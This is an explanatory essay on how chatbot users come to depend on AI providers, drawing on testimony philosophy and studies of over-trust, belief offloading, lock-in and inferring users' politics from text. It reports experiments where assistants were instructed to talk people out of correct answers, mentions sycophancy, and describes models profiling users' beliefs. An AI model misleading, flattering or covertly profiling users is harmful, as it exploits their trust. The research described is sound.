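# Epistemic dependence on AI providers and what repeated use reveals about users' beliefs

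## Learning from a chatbot and depending on the company behind it

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because someone else has grounds for it that one cannot check oneself. Patients depend in this way on doctors, and doctors on the laboratories that run their tests. People who learn from chatbots, programs that use an AI model to answer questions in ordinary language, come to depend in the same way on the companies that run them. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Many of them want help with writing or practical tasks, but the share who come for information has grown. Users sought information in 24 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025, up from 14 per cent a year earlier, according to Tech Digest's report on a working paper in which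 OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations.

Ruth, an invented user, translates technical manuals from home. In May, at a short appointment, her doctor tells her that her irregular heartbeat comes from premature ventricular contractions. That evening she asks a chatbot what the words mean, and over the next weeks she asks whether she should give up coffee, whether it is safe to run, and what the tablets her doctor mentioned do. In August she asks the assistant inside her tax software whether she can deduct the cost of the room she works in. By October she is asking the chatbot what two candidates would do about health insurance, and whether a ballot measure on rents would lower them. When she votes in November, she holds dozens of beliefs that she did not hold in the spring, and her only reason for most of them is that the chatbot told her so. She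 has also unintentionally left a record of what frightens her, roughly what she earns, and which candidate she was leaning towards in the first week of October.

Her widening use is typical, at least by OpenAI's count. Six months after signing up, users send about 50 per cent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to a company post relayed by TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes the same broadening in aggregated data from its individual plans. Message counts don't show how many of the answers people believed, or how much they engaged in belief offloading, which means letting an AI system's output form, keep or revise a belief for them.

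### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them. They included that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction, the diagnosis used here for Ruth. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life was too short to do it for all of them. This raises the question of whether the beliefs were irrational.

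Hardwig thought not. The cardiologist has evidence that Ruth's extra beats are premature ventricular contractions. Ruth has none, because she cannot read a heart tracing. But she may have good reason to think that the cardiologist has good reason to believe it, since the cardiologist trained for years, holds a licence and looked at the tracing. On Hardwig's account, that is enough to make Ruth's belief rational.

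This is an odd sort of reason, though, because everything Ruth knows here is about the cardiologist rather than her heart. Hardwig denied that it counts as evidence for p. The case for the diagnosis gets no stronger when Ruth learns that her doctor has made it. A chain of people who each believe p on the next person's authority is only any good if it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

Ruth's dependence on the doctor goes beyond not having made the inquiry herself. She could perhaps never learn to make it, cannot judge whether the evidence is good, and might not understand it if the doctor explained it. Hardwig held that she may rationally believe the doctor all the same, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think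 for oneself". Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, and getting a second opinion would only mean depending on another expert. Experts also depend on one another within their own fields. Hardwig's example was a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

He did allow that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, who is lying or hiding a mistake, or who is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between two cardiologists, because each can test the other's argument and so expose any bias. Ruth cannot test the argument, so her belief has to depend on the source's honesty and interests where a specialist's could depend on evidence.

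Philosophers treat all this as testimony, meaning any telling, in or out of court. People depend on it far more than they tend to notice. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, pointed out that a person knows even her own birthday only because others told her. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it provides knowledge.

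The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main positions on when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, among whom the entry counts Hardwig, hold that a hearer may believe what she hears unless she has reason to doubt it. Reductionism looks too strict for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and for small children, who have had no chance to check their parents' record. Non-reductionism looks too lax if aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, yet would be foolish to believe it. Some philosophers therefore hold that the hearer needs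 at least modest reasons for confidence and that the speaker must in fact be reliable.

Ruth has some evidence of the chatbot's reliability, because she could check some of its answers, such as where a figure goes on the tax form. But reliability varies by subject, which is one of the standard objections to treating testimony as a single category, and correct answers about forms are weak evidence for its answers about hearts. It is also unclear whether a chatbot testifies at all. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, which runs such models, start from Hardwig's account and acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate. They set the dispute aside. In their view, the systems' effect on people is what matters for ethics and safety, and an output can be justified if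 the system reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything.

The company matters whichever side is right. If a chatbot has no grounds of its own, Hardwig's chain must continue to the people who wrote the texts the model learned from, and Ruth must rely on the company to have passed their knowledge along intact. If reliable tracking is enough, she still needs some reason to think that the system is reliable about hearts and will remain so, which she can get only from the company or from outsiders who have tested its product.

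### What lies between the question and the answer

A chatbot may involve two kinds of business, a provider and a deployer. The provider runs the model, holds the records of conversations and can change how the model answers. A deployer builds its own product on a provider's model and sets the model's instructions for that product. Ruth used a provider's own app to ask about her heart and the election. She asked the tax question through a deployer, the software firm, and may not have noticed that another company's model wrote the reply.

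When Ruth types a question, the service puts instructions in front of it that users normally do not see. These instructions, often called a system prompt, set the model's role, tone and limits. The service may also add notes from memory, which are facts about Ruth that the chatbot keeps for later conversations ("has a heart condition, runs twice a week"). It adds the earlier messages of the same conversation and sometimes pages from a web search. The model answers using all of this text, and the service stores the exchange. Because the model also uses text that users did not write, two people who type identical words can get different answers.

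| Part of the service | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, by retraining or replacing it | The provider; outsiders too, if the provider publishes the model |
| Hidden instructions | The provider in its own app, the deployer in its product | Whoever wrote them, and the provider that runs them; normally not the user |
| Memory | The chatbot, which adds notes as it goes; the provider; the user, as far as the product allows | The provider, and the user in whatever form the product displays it |
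| Stored conversations | The provider or deployer, which decides how long to keep them; the user, who can often delete them | The user, the company that keeps them, and anyone who gets access through a court order or a break-in |

How much control users have depends on the product. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, reported that people who use Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistant, cannot delete its memories one by one. The provider can also make most changes without any visible sign. If it replaced the model or rewrote the instructions overnight, Ruth would open the same window and carry on as before. The confidence she had built up since May would be based on a system that no longer existed in that form.

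### A library, a search engine and a teacher

People depended on others for knowledge long before chatbots existed. Chatbots differ from older sources in how much anyone learns about the person using them, and in whether that person can be given a different answer from everyone else.

Library staff can see which books Ruth borrowed, but not which paragraph alarmed her or what she concluded from it. The next borrower also reads the same printed page. A publisher who wanted to mislead her about her heart would have to mislead every reader, including cardiologists, who would object. The scrutiny by peers that Hardwig says exposes bias therefore protects laypeople too, as long as they read the same text as experts.

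A search company learns more about Ruth. Six months of queries and clicks would show it her diagnosis, her tax problem and her interest in the election, and it can reorder the results for her. But the pages it links to are mostly public and carry somebody's name, so others can read and dispute them. This contrast with chatbots is fading, because search companies now place AI-written answers above the links and people ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search box. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, so the fraction is rough.

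Human tutors are the hardest case for anyone who thinks chatbots are new in kind, because good tutors also personalise, changing their answers according to what they know or infer about the person. A good private tutor learns a pupil's mistakes, worries and opinions and adapts explanations to them, which is what people pay tutors for. A tutor can abuse personalisation too, but has only a handful of pupils and an imperfect memory, and parents or other teachers hear some of what goes on. A provider can keep a word-for-word record of its dealings with hundreds of millions of people, and a single change to the chatbot's instructions can alter the answers for all of them, or for a group the provider selects. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to personalise much more, recalling a user's history and preferences over long periods and anticipating needs before the user voices them. Much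 of this would be welcome to users like Ruth, who wants her heart condition taken into account when she asks about running.

### The argument from dependence to trust

These features of chatbots support an argument that runs as follows.

1. A person who learns from a chatbot over months comes to depend on it for many beliefs that she has not checked and mostly could not check.
2. The same use produces belief exposure: the provider can learn what she believes and values, from what she states and from what her questions imply.
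3. That knowledge gives the provider, or anyone who gains the provider's access, means of influencing her.
4. Relying on the chatbot therefore takes more trust than accurate answers alone can earn.

Dependence alone is not a reason to object to chatbots. If Hardwig is right, it is often rational, and Ruth may well understand her heart better in November than she would have without the chatbot. Belief exposure varies widely among users. Someone who asks only for definitions reveals little, but Ruth explained her circumstances each time because that made the answers more useful.

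Most of the dispute concerns influence. A company may have the means to steer someone without using them, and those means may be weak. Knowing that Ruth worries about her insurance helps a persuader only if arguments that exploit the worry move her more than generic arguments would. Experiments can test this. If they show that such knowledge adds almost nothing, the argument loses much of its force, though Ruth could still object to strangers reading about her heart.

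A chatbot could make only true statements about the two candidates and still mislead Ruth through its selection of facts. A run of correct answers in June also doesn't guarantee how the company will act in October, or show what it will do with her conversations. For this reason, philosophers distinguish reliance, which requires only that a thing work, from trust, which also concerns the good faith of whoever is behind it. Hardwig's layperson had reason to hesitate when the expert had a stake in the matter, and AI providers have interests of their own. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after the company began selling advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI now earns money from businesses that want to influence what its users choose, though this does not show that advertisers affect the answers.

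A provider caught steering its users would risk losing them, but somebody has to catch it, and nobody else sees the answers Ruth gets. She could ask a neighbour to put the same question about the ballot measure and compare the replies. They would probably differ anyway for innocent reasons, such as the neighbour's memory notes, slightly different wording, or chance in how the model picks its words.

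## How repeated use turns into reliance

By October Ruth was asking the chatbot things without first wondering whether she should. On the scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, this is mild dependence, because she consults it out of habit but manages without it. Experiments with AI advisers suggest that many people trust the adviser from the first conversation, rather than trusting it a little more after each good answer. They go on trusting it because they seldom find out when it was wrong.

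### When someone has offloaded a belief

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish belief offloading from ordinary cognitive offloading, which means letting objects do some of one's mental work. Someone who stores a phone number in her phone has offloaded a piece of information, and the number commits her to nothing. A belief guides what she does and what she infers, and other people can hold her to it. On their definition, an exchange with an AI system counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets three conditions:

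1. *Uptake.* The person comes to believe something because of the system's output. Its recommendation, summary or framing made a real causal difference.
2. *Formation.* She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. *Integration.* The belief lasts, and goes on guiding her thinking and actions in other settings.

The definition is looser than "if and only if" suggests, because the paper adds that a case may already qualify on uptake and formation alone. It also distinguishes offloading from delegation, in which a person has the system gather material but reaches the conclusion herself.

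Ruth did not offload her belief about her diagnosis onto the chatbot, because the diagnosis came from her doctor and the chatbot only explained it. But suppose the chatbot then told her she didn't need to give up coffee, and she believed it for that reason, kept drinking coffee, and in September reassured a friend who had the same complaint. That belief meets every condition. The tax answer meets the uptake and formation conditions once she claims the deduction, and the integration condition if she claims it again next year without asking. On the ballot measure, she delegated if she asked for the best arguments on each side and weighed them. If she instead asked whether the measure would lower rents, was told it would, and voted for it, she offloaded the belief, at least on the looser reading. Her vote counts even if she later forgets the reason for it, so integration seems to matter less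 for elections than for health.

Offloading one belief to an AI system can also lead a person to adopt others. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI system decide which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report.

None of the conditions concerns whether the belief is true or the source is reliable. If Ruth relied on her cardiologist instead of the chatbot, her belief in the diagnosis would meet them all, and Hardwig thought that kind of belief rational. The paper tries to exclude human testimony by saying that an AI system generates or synthesises a claim, while a human witness passes one on. But a doctor who reads a heart tracing also produces a claim that her patient could not have reached alone. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often people offload beliefs or how much this harms them.

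### Trust that starts high

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. In the first three experiments, participants got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

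The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The third experiment, with 420 students, made this last conversation especially hard for the assistant, which had to talk each student out of the correct answer they had been most confident about. The table shows how many students who talked with the assistant switched to its wrong answer.

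| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The gap in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, so without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The second experiment gave the same result with questions the students felt unsure about. There, 90 per cent adopted the assistant's answer when it had always been right, and 89 per cent did when it had always been wrong.

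In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used adults recruited online, AI advisers persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and defer only once the assistant had proved reliable. After four conversations in which the AI had been right, it persuaded 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. An unplanned comparison that better accounted for whether the adviser was arguing for a truth or a falsehood showed an increase from 74 to 90 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems and rarely gain it, since they start with so much.

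Participants sometimes noticed the errors and followed the advice anyway. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent took its answer in the last conversation. The researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead students, but students thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as deliberate instructions. A user who catches a chatbot in an error may therefore not know whether it was accidental.

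The experiments show little about how people verify answers, because the researchers told participants not to consult outside sources, as Ruth could have done, and excluded those who admitted doing so. During the conversations, about half asked probing questions and 31 per cent openly disagreed. The participants also earned nothing for being right, and the researchers measured their beliefs straight after conversations that averaged little more than a minute in the first experiment, far less than six months of use.

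Other studies suggest that people rely too much on AI even when they have an incentive to be accurate or can choose not to consult it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could choose whether to consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Good advice raised their scores, and bad advice lowered them below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant made people more confident whether its advice was good or bad.

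Some of the initial trust in AI may come from distrust of other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and AI 28 per cent, but preferred AI for factual questions. Those who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. The sample is small and the study exploratory, but it suggests that people may start to rely on a chatbot before it has given them any good answers.

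If trust starts high, individual users' behaviour may change little with repeated use. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found only small changes. Individuals' messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2 per cent. Heavy users already behaved differently from lighter users in their early conversations. These results are in some tension with OpenAI's finding that people's use grows and broadens after they sign up, although the products and measures differ. The Copilot records don't show what users believed either.

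Some evidence points to growing confidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that over three waves of questioning, participants' confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 per cent, without a matching improvement in what they could solve alone. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, but trust may just as easily have led them to use it more.

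### Checking, and when not to bother

Ruth's tax software is an organisation-backed adviser, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines as a system that people reasonably take to speak for a company, hospital or government office. The paper reviews other researchers' experiments and separates scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

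All 18 studies in the paper's table examined reliance, while six also examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Few used a real organisation's adviser. So nobody knows how often customers check what a company's chatbot tells them, or whether they check it less than they would an ordinary web page. The paper cites a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

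The reviewed studies show what makes checking more or less likely to help. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because it made checking easier. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a study of 77 people whose assistant gave them some false information, those who relied on the assistant too much tended to paste whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a falsehood after hesitating over it.

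However, many regular users say they check a lot. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and 68 per cent said they always verified factual content. The correlation between trust and checking was practically nil (0.01), so people who trusted chatbots more did not tend to report less checking. For these users, checking seems to be a routine that is compatible with trust.

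But most of them were young students in technical fields, describing their own habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they verified everything also accepted AI summaries uncritically. And a one-time survey cannot show whether people check more than they used to. Jones and colleagues' first experiment provides better evidence that people can become more careful. As students learned the correct answers, the share persuaded by the unhelpful assistant fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth.

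Ruth may also be right not to check. Relying on her own judgement is also risky. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Suppose that on some subject she would be right half the time and the chatbot nine times in ten. Unless she can tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all. Hardwig makes the same argument, without the numbers, for deferring to experts.

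The argument only works if she has good reason to believe the "nine times in ten". She cannot get that from the conversations if people follow an always-wrong assistant as readily as an always-right one. But four rounds of feedback cut the share who followed the always-wrong assistant from 48 to 21 per cent, so she could learn a good deal by looking up a few answers on each subject. Tax guidance is easy to look up, but whether a ballot measure lowered rents may remain in dispute for years after the vote.

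### The autonomy trap

In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2023) is less concerned with people who believe chatbots than with people who order them around. She uses "autonomy" in Immanuel Kant's sense, which means governing one's choices by reasons rather than acting on whatever impulse is strongest.

1. People keep their autonomy only by dealing with others who can demand reasons from them and refuse.
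2. Someone who can simply give orders never has to justify them, so her capacity to govern herself weakens.
3. Chatbots converse as if they had reasons of their own, but companies design them to comply.
4. Giving orders to chatbots for years therefore does to users what unchecked authority does to anyone.

Rini draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget for the claim about authority, and her main example is parenthood. Parents of small children are tempted to rule by command, but wise parents gradually give way to argument as the child grows. Because a chatbot doesn't mature as a child does, Rini recommends that users treat it, at least sometimes, as if it had a mind, by asking for its opinion, inviting it to disagree, and taking its arguments seriously.

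The step from parents to chatbot users is the most open to doubt. Piaget watched Swiss children playing marbles and found that they followed the rules better once they had a say in making them. This is evidence about people who live under rules, but Rini's claim is that giving orders damages the person who gives them. She draws this from a more general passage and offers no data on chatbot users. Unlike a parent giving orders to a child, Ruth doesn't override anyone's wishes when she asks a chatbot for a shorter explanation. Ruth also spends the rest of her day with clients and neighbours who do answer back. The argument works only if chatbots resemble people closely enough that commanding them forms the same habit, which researchers could test.

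Rini foresees the objection that arguing with a chatbot exposes people to manipulation by whoever controls it. She replies that if users demand reasons, the argument will expose bad motives. Jones and colleagues' third experiment supports this only in part. In the first four conversations without feedback, assistants persuaded 81 per cent of the students who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 48 per cent when arguing for a false one. True answers had no such advantage when students saw only a one-line hint, so discussion did help students recognise the truth. But in the last round, where the assistant was always wrong, 42 per cent gave in after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent after a hint.

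A passage in Rini's paper supports the opposing view. She discusses the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that people can follow orders they don't understand and still be free, provided they understand why they should follow them. Ruth, for example, doesn't understand the chemistry of her tablets but has good reason to take them. Rini accepts a similar view of complex systems, as long as people share control over what the systems are for. Ruth has no such control over her chatbot, because the provider decides its purposes.

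### The lock-in hypothesis

Mistakes that users pick up from a chatbot may also spread. Providers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, so a belief that users took from one model can reach the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. Suppose many people get the idea from a chatbot that the measure on Ruth's ballot would lower rents. They repeat it online, and a provider trains a later model on what they wrote. When the same claim appears in that model's answers, they take it as independent confirmation, even though it came from their own writing.

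Qiu and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. In every round the AI pools everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with her own measurements. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the old evidence by

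(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

The paper describes this condition as weak, because with 100 people and one AI both weights need only exceed 0.1. But that assumes the AI gives each person the same weight regardless of how many people there are. If it divided a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Ruth probably trusts it more than herself about hearts, but perhaps not about rents on her own street. The paper also acknowledges that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems acquire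 independently of people, could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

They then simulated the process in natural language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that the people consulted and that learned its views from them. Over 200 rounds on one topic, opinions that had started in two camps became tightly clustered. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

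The simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so their convergence is not very surprising. Real crowds may also behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed groups.

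For a test on real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in return for sharing their data. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. Their main test used concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

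Over about a year, diversity on these subjects fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger result was that, on the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, though some other measures gave a different result for one version. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures showed a downward shift after version changes, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant.

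These data show which subjects people typed about, not what they believed. Someone who asks about fewer religions may hold the same faith as before, and a narrower range of concepts need not be less accurate. The researchers also assumed that these users resembled those whose data OpenAI trained on, and did not observe the users' own messages going into a new model and coming back out. Something else may have changed when the model versions did, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger release of WildChat with Copilot's records and found that the WildChat release over-represents expert users and contains much automated traffic. Qiu and colleagues had removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, but this does not make the remaining users typical.

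A single user might get stuck with old preferences even if society does not. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which a user trusts an assistant because it closely matches her values. She then uses it more, and it holds her to the preferences it learned earlier. Sycophancy would make this worse by hiding the signs that her views and the assistant's now differ. This result also comes from a model.

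*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the loop between people and AI systems "genuinely unknown". Qiu and colleagues propose studying them with randomised experiments. AI companies could run these most easily, since they control the chatbots and hold the longest records of what each user asked. Outside researchers could build a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies for some volunteers but not others.

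## How a series of questions reveals what a person believes

Ruth asked the chatbot whether the ballot measure on rents would finally stop landlords putting them up every year. She never said what she thought of the measure, but her question assumes that landlords raise rents every year and ought to be stopped. An opponent of the measure would probably have worded it differently. Over six months she has left many such clues, including some about how she makes up her mind.

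| What Ruth does | What someone reading the record might conclude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks four times about one candidate's health plan and once about the other's | She is leaning towards the first candidate | The first plan is harder to follow, or it worries her |
| Asks whether the measure will "finally" stop rent rises | She supports it | She copied the wording from a leaflet |
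| Disputes the claim that rent limits discourage building, but not the claim that they keep tenants in their homes | She supports the measure and tests only unwelcome claims | She had already looked up the other claim |
| Stops objecting once the chatbot gives figures from her own city | Local figures persuade her more than economic theory does | She got tired of arguing |
| Accepts every answer about her tablets | She cannot check medical claims | She also asked the pharmacist |

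Knowing what changes Ruth's mind and what she cannot check would help anyone who wanted to influence her. She would be less likely to notice a false answer about her tablets than one about local rents.

Some chatbots already note habits of this kind. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reprinted parts of a summary that ChatGPT had compiled by 2025 about the software developer Simon Willison. According to the summary, he "frequently cross-validates information", particularly on emissions estimates, prices and political events. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) prompted a model to profile people by the recurring topics, tone, humour and omissions in their ChatGPT messages. Omissions are hard to interpret, since Ruth may avoid a subject because it bores her, embarrasses her, or is something she discusses with her sister.

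Most people state few political opinions to a chatbot. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them, using a broad definition that included requests for help with official forms. About 65 per cent of the political messages asked for information, and 9 per cent offered an opinion or argument. In WildChat, the collection that Qiu and colleagues used, users stated a position of their own in 8.2 per cent of political conversations, compared with 27.8 per cent in a collection of chats that people had chosen to share by public link. Among American users of WildChat, this share rose by 8.5 percentage points when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election.

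Zu warns against treating prompts as ready-made data on attitudes. But the study coded neutral questions as expressing no position, and did not test whether they predict the asker's position.

### Guessing a party from forum posts

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), an early ETH Zurich study of what large language models can infer about a writer, tested whether GPT-4 could guess personal attributes from Reddit posts. It was up to 85 per cent accurate, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*. In March 2026, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, tested whether models could tell American Republicans from Democrats, even when the writers weren't discussing politics.

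They first took 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, a site where two users argued for and against a proposition. The arguments came from 3,511 people who had named their party on the site, split almost evenly between the two parties. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers sampled 1,000 people from a conservative discussion group and 1,000 from a Democratic one, choosing those whose comments other members had generally voted up. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from other groups. Because most Reddit comments are very short, they combined each person's comments in a group into a single text. Five readers checked a sample of the party labels, and their majority verdict matched 92 per cent of the labels.

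OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B read one text at a time, named a party, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it names a party with the share of that party's supporters it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534, so one text revealed fairly little on average. But GPT-4o was more accurate when it was more confident, scoring around 0.5 on the texts with its lowest confidence ratings and above 0.8 on those with its highest.

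The researchers then combined the guesses about each person. One method averaged them, giving more weight to confident guesses. Another took a majority vote among only the model's most confident guesses. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on texts outside the politics category.

| GPT-4o's basis for its guess | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a person's texts, weighted by confidence | 0.682 | 0.772 |
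| Only the person's highest-confidence texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |

The gain from confidence weighting was 0.063 on Debate.org and 0.166 on Reddit. The number of texts per user may explain much of the difference, since Reddit users had about 23 each, including political ones, and Debate.org users had about six.

Some subjects revealed more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o did almost as well with arguments about religion (0.742) as with arguments about politics (0.750). It scored 0.687 on health and did worse on sport, music and films. The health score doesn't show that Ruth's questions about her heart reveal her party, because people on a debating site argue about health policy, and "abortion" was among the health words associated with high confidence. So were "Tesla" in texts about cars and "Taylor Swift" in texts about music. Both parties could use such words, because the model could also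 draw on the context. When the researchers used classifiers to remove texts with possible political content, accuracy remained well above chance.

Two differences suggest that chatbot conversations would reveal less than these forum posts. People post on forums to express views to an audience, whereas Zu found that chatbot users mostly want information or help with a text. Lee and colleagues also chose people with a clear party allegiance and gave the models only two answers to pick from. Many of Ruth's neighbours may support neither party, but a model under the same instructions would still have assigned them one.

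Other differences could make beliefs easier to infer from chatbot conversations than from forum posts. A chat history can run to thousands of messages, many on subjects that people would not discuss in public, and a chatbot can ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between inferred and measured personality when the chatbot steered the conversation to draw out relevant information, and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.) So the forum results show that models have learned which interests and turns of phrase go with which party, but not how accurately they can infer a chatbot user's party.

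### How weak clues add up

Combining texts helped because independent clues multiply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows by how much. For two competing views, A and B, it can be written as

odds of A after a message = odds of A before it × (chance of the message if A is true ÷ chance of the message if B is true).

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that an analyst with access to Ruth's messages starts with even odds that she supports the rent measure. Suppose also that each message is 1.2 times as likely to come from a supporter as from an opponent, because 12 in 100 supporters would send it and 10 in 100 opponents. After one message the odds are 1.2 to 1, or 55 per cent, which is barely better than a coin toss. After twenty they are

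1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

This multiplication is only correct if the messages are independent, meaning that among people on the same side, those who send one of the messages are no more likely to send the others. Ruth's messages are unlikely to meet this condition. If she reads a leaflet over dinner and then asks six questions about it, the six questions partly repeat the same clue. If the twenty messages overlap so much that they count as only eight, the odds are

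1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 to 1, or about 81 per cent.

An analyst who ignored the overlap would expect to be wrong about one in 40 such people, but would be wrong about nearly one in five.

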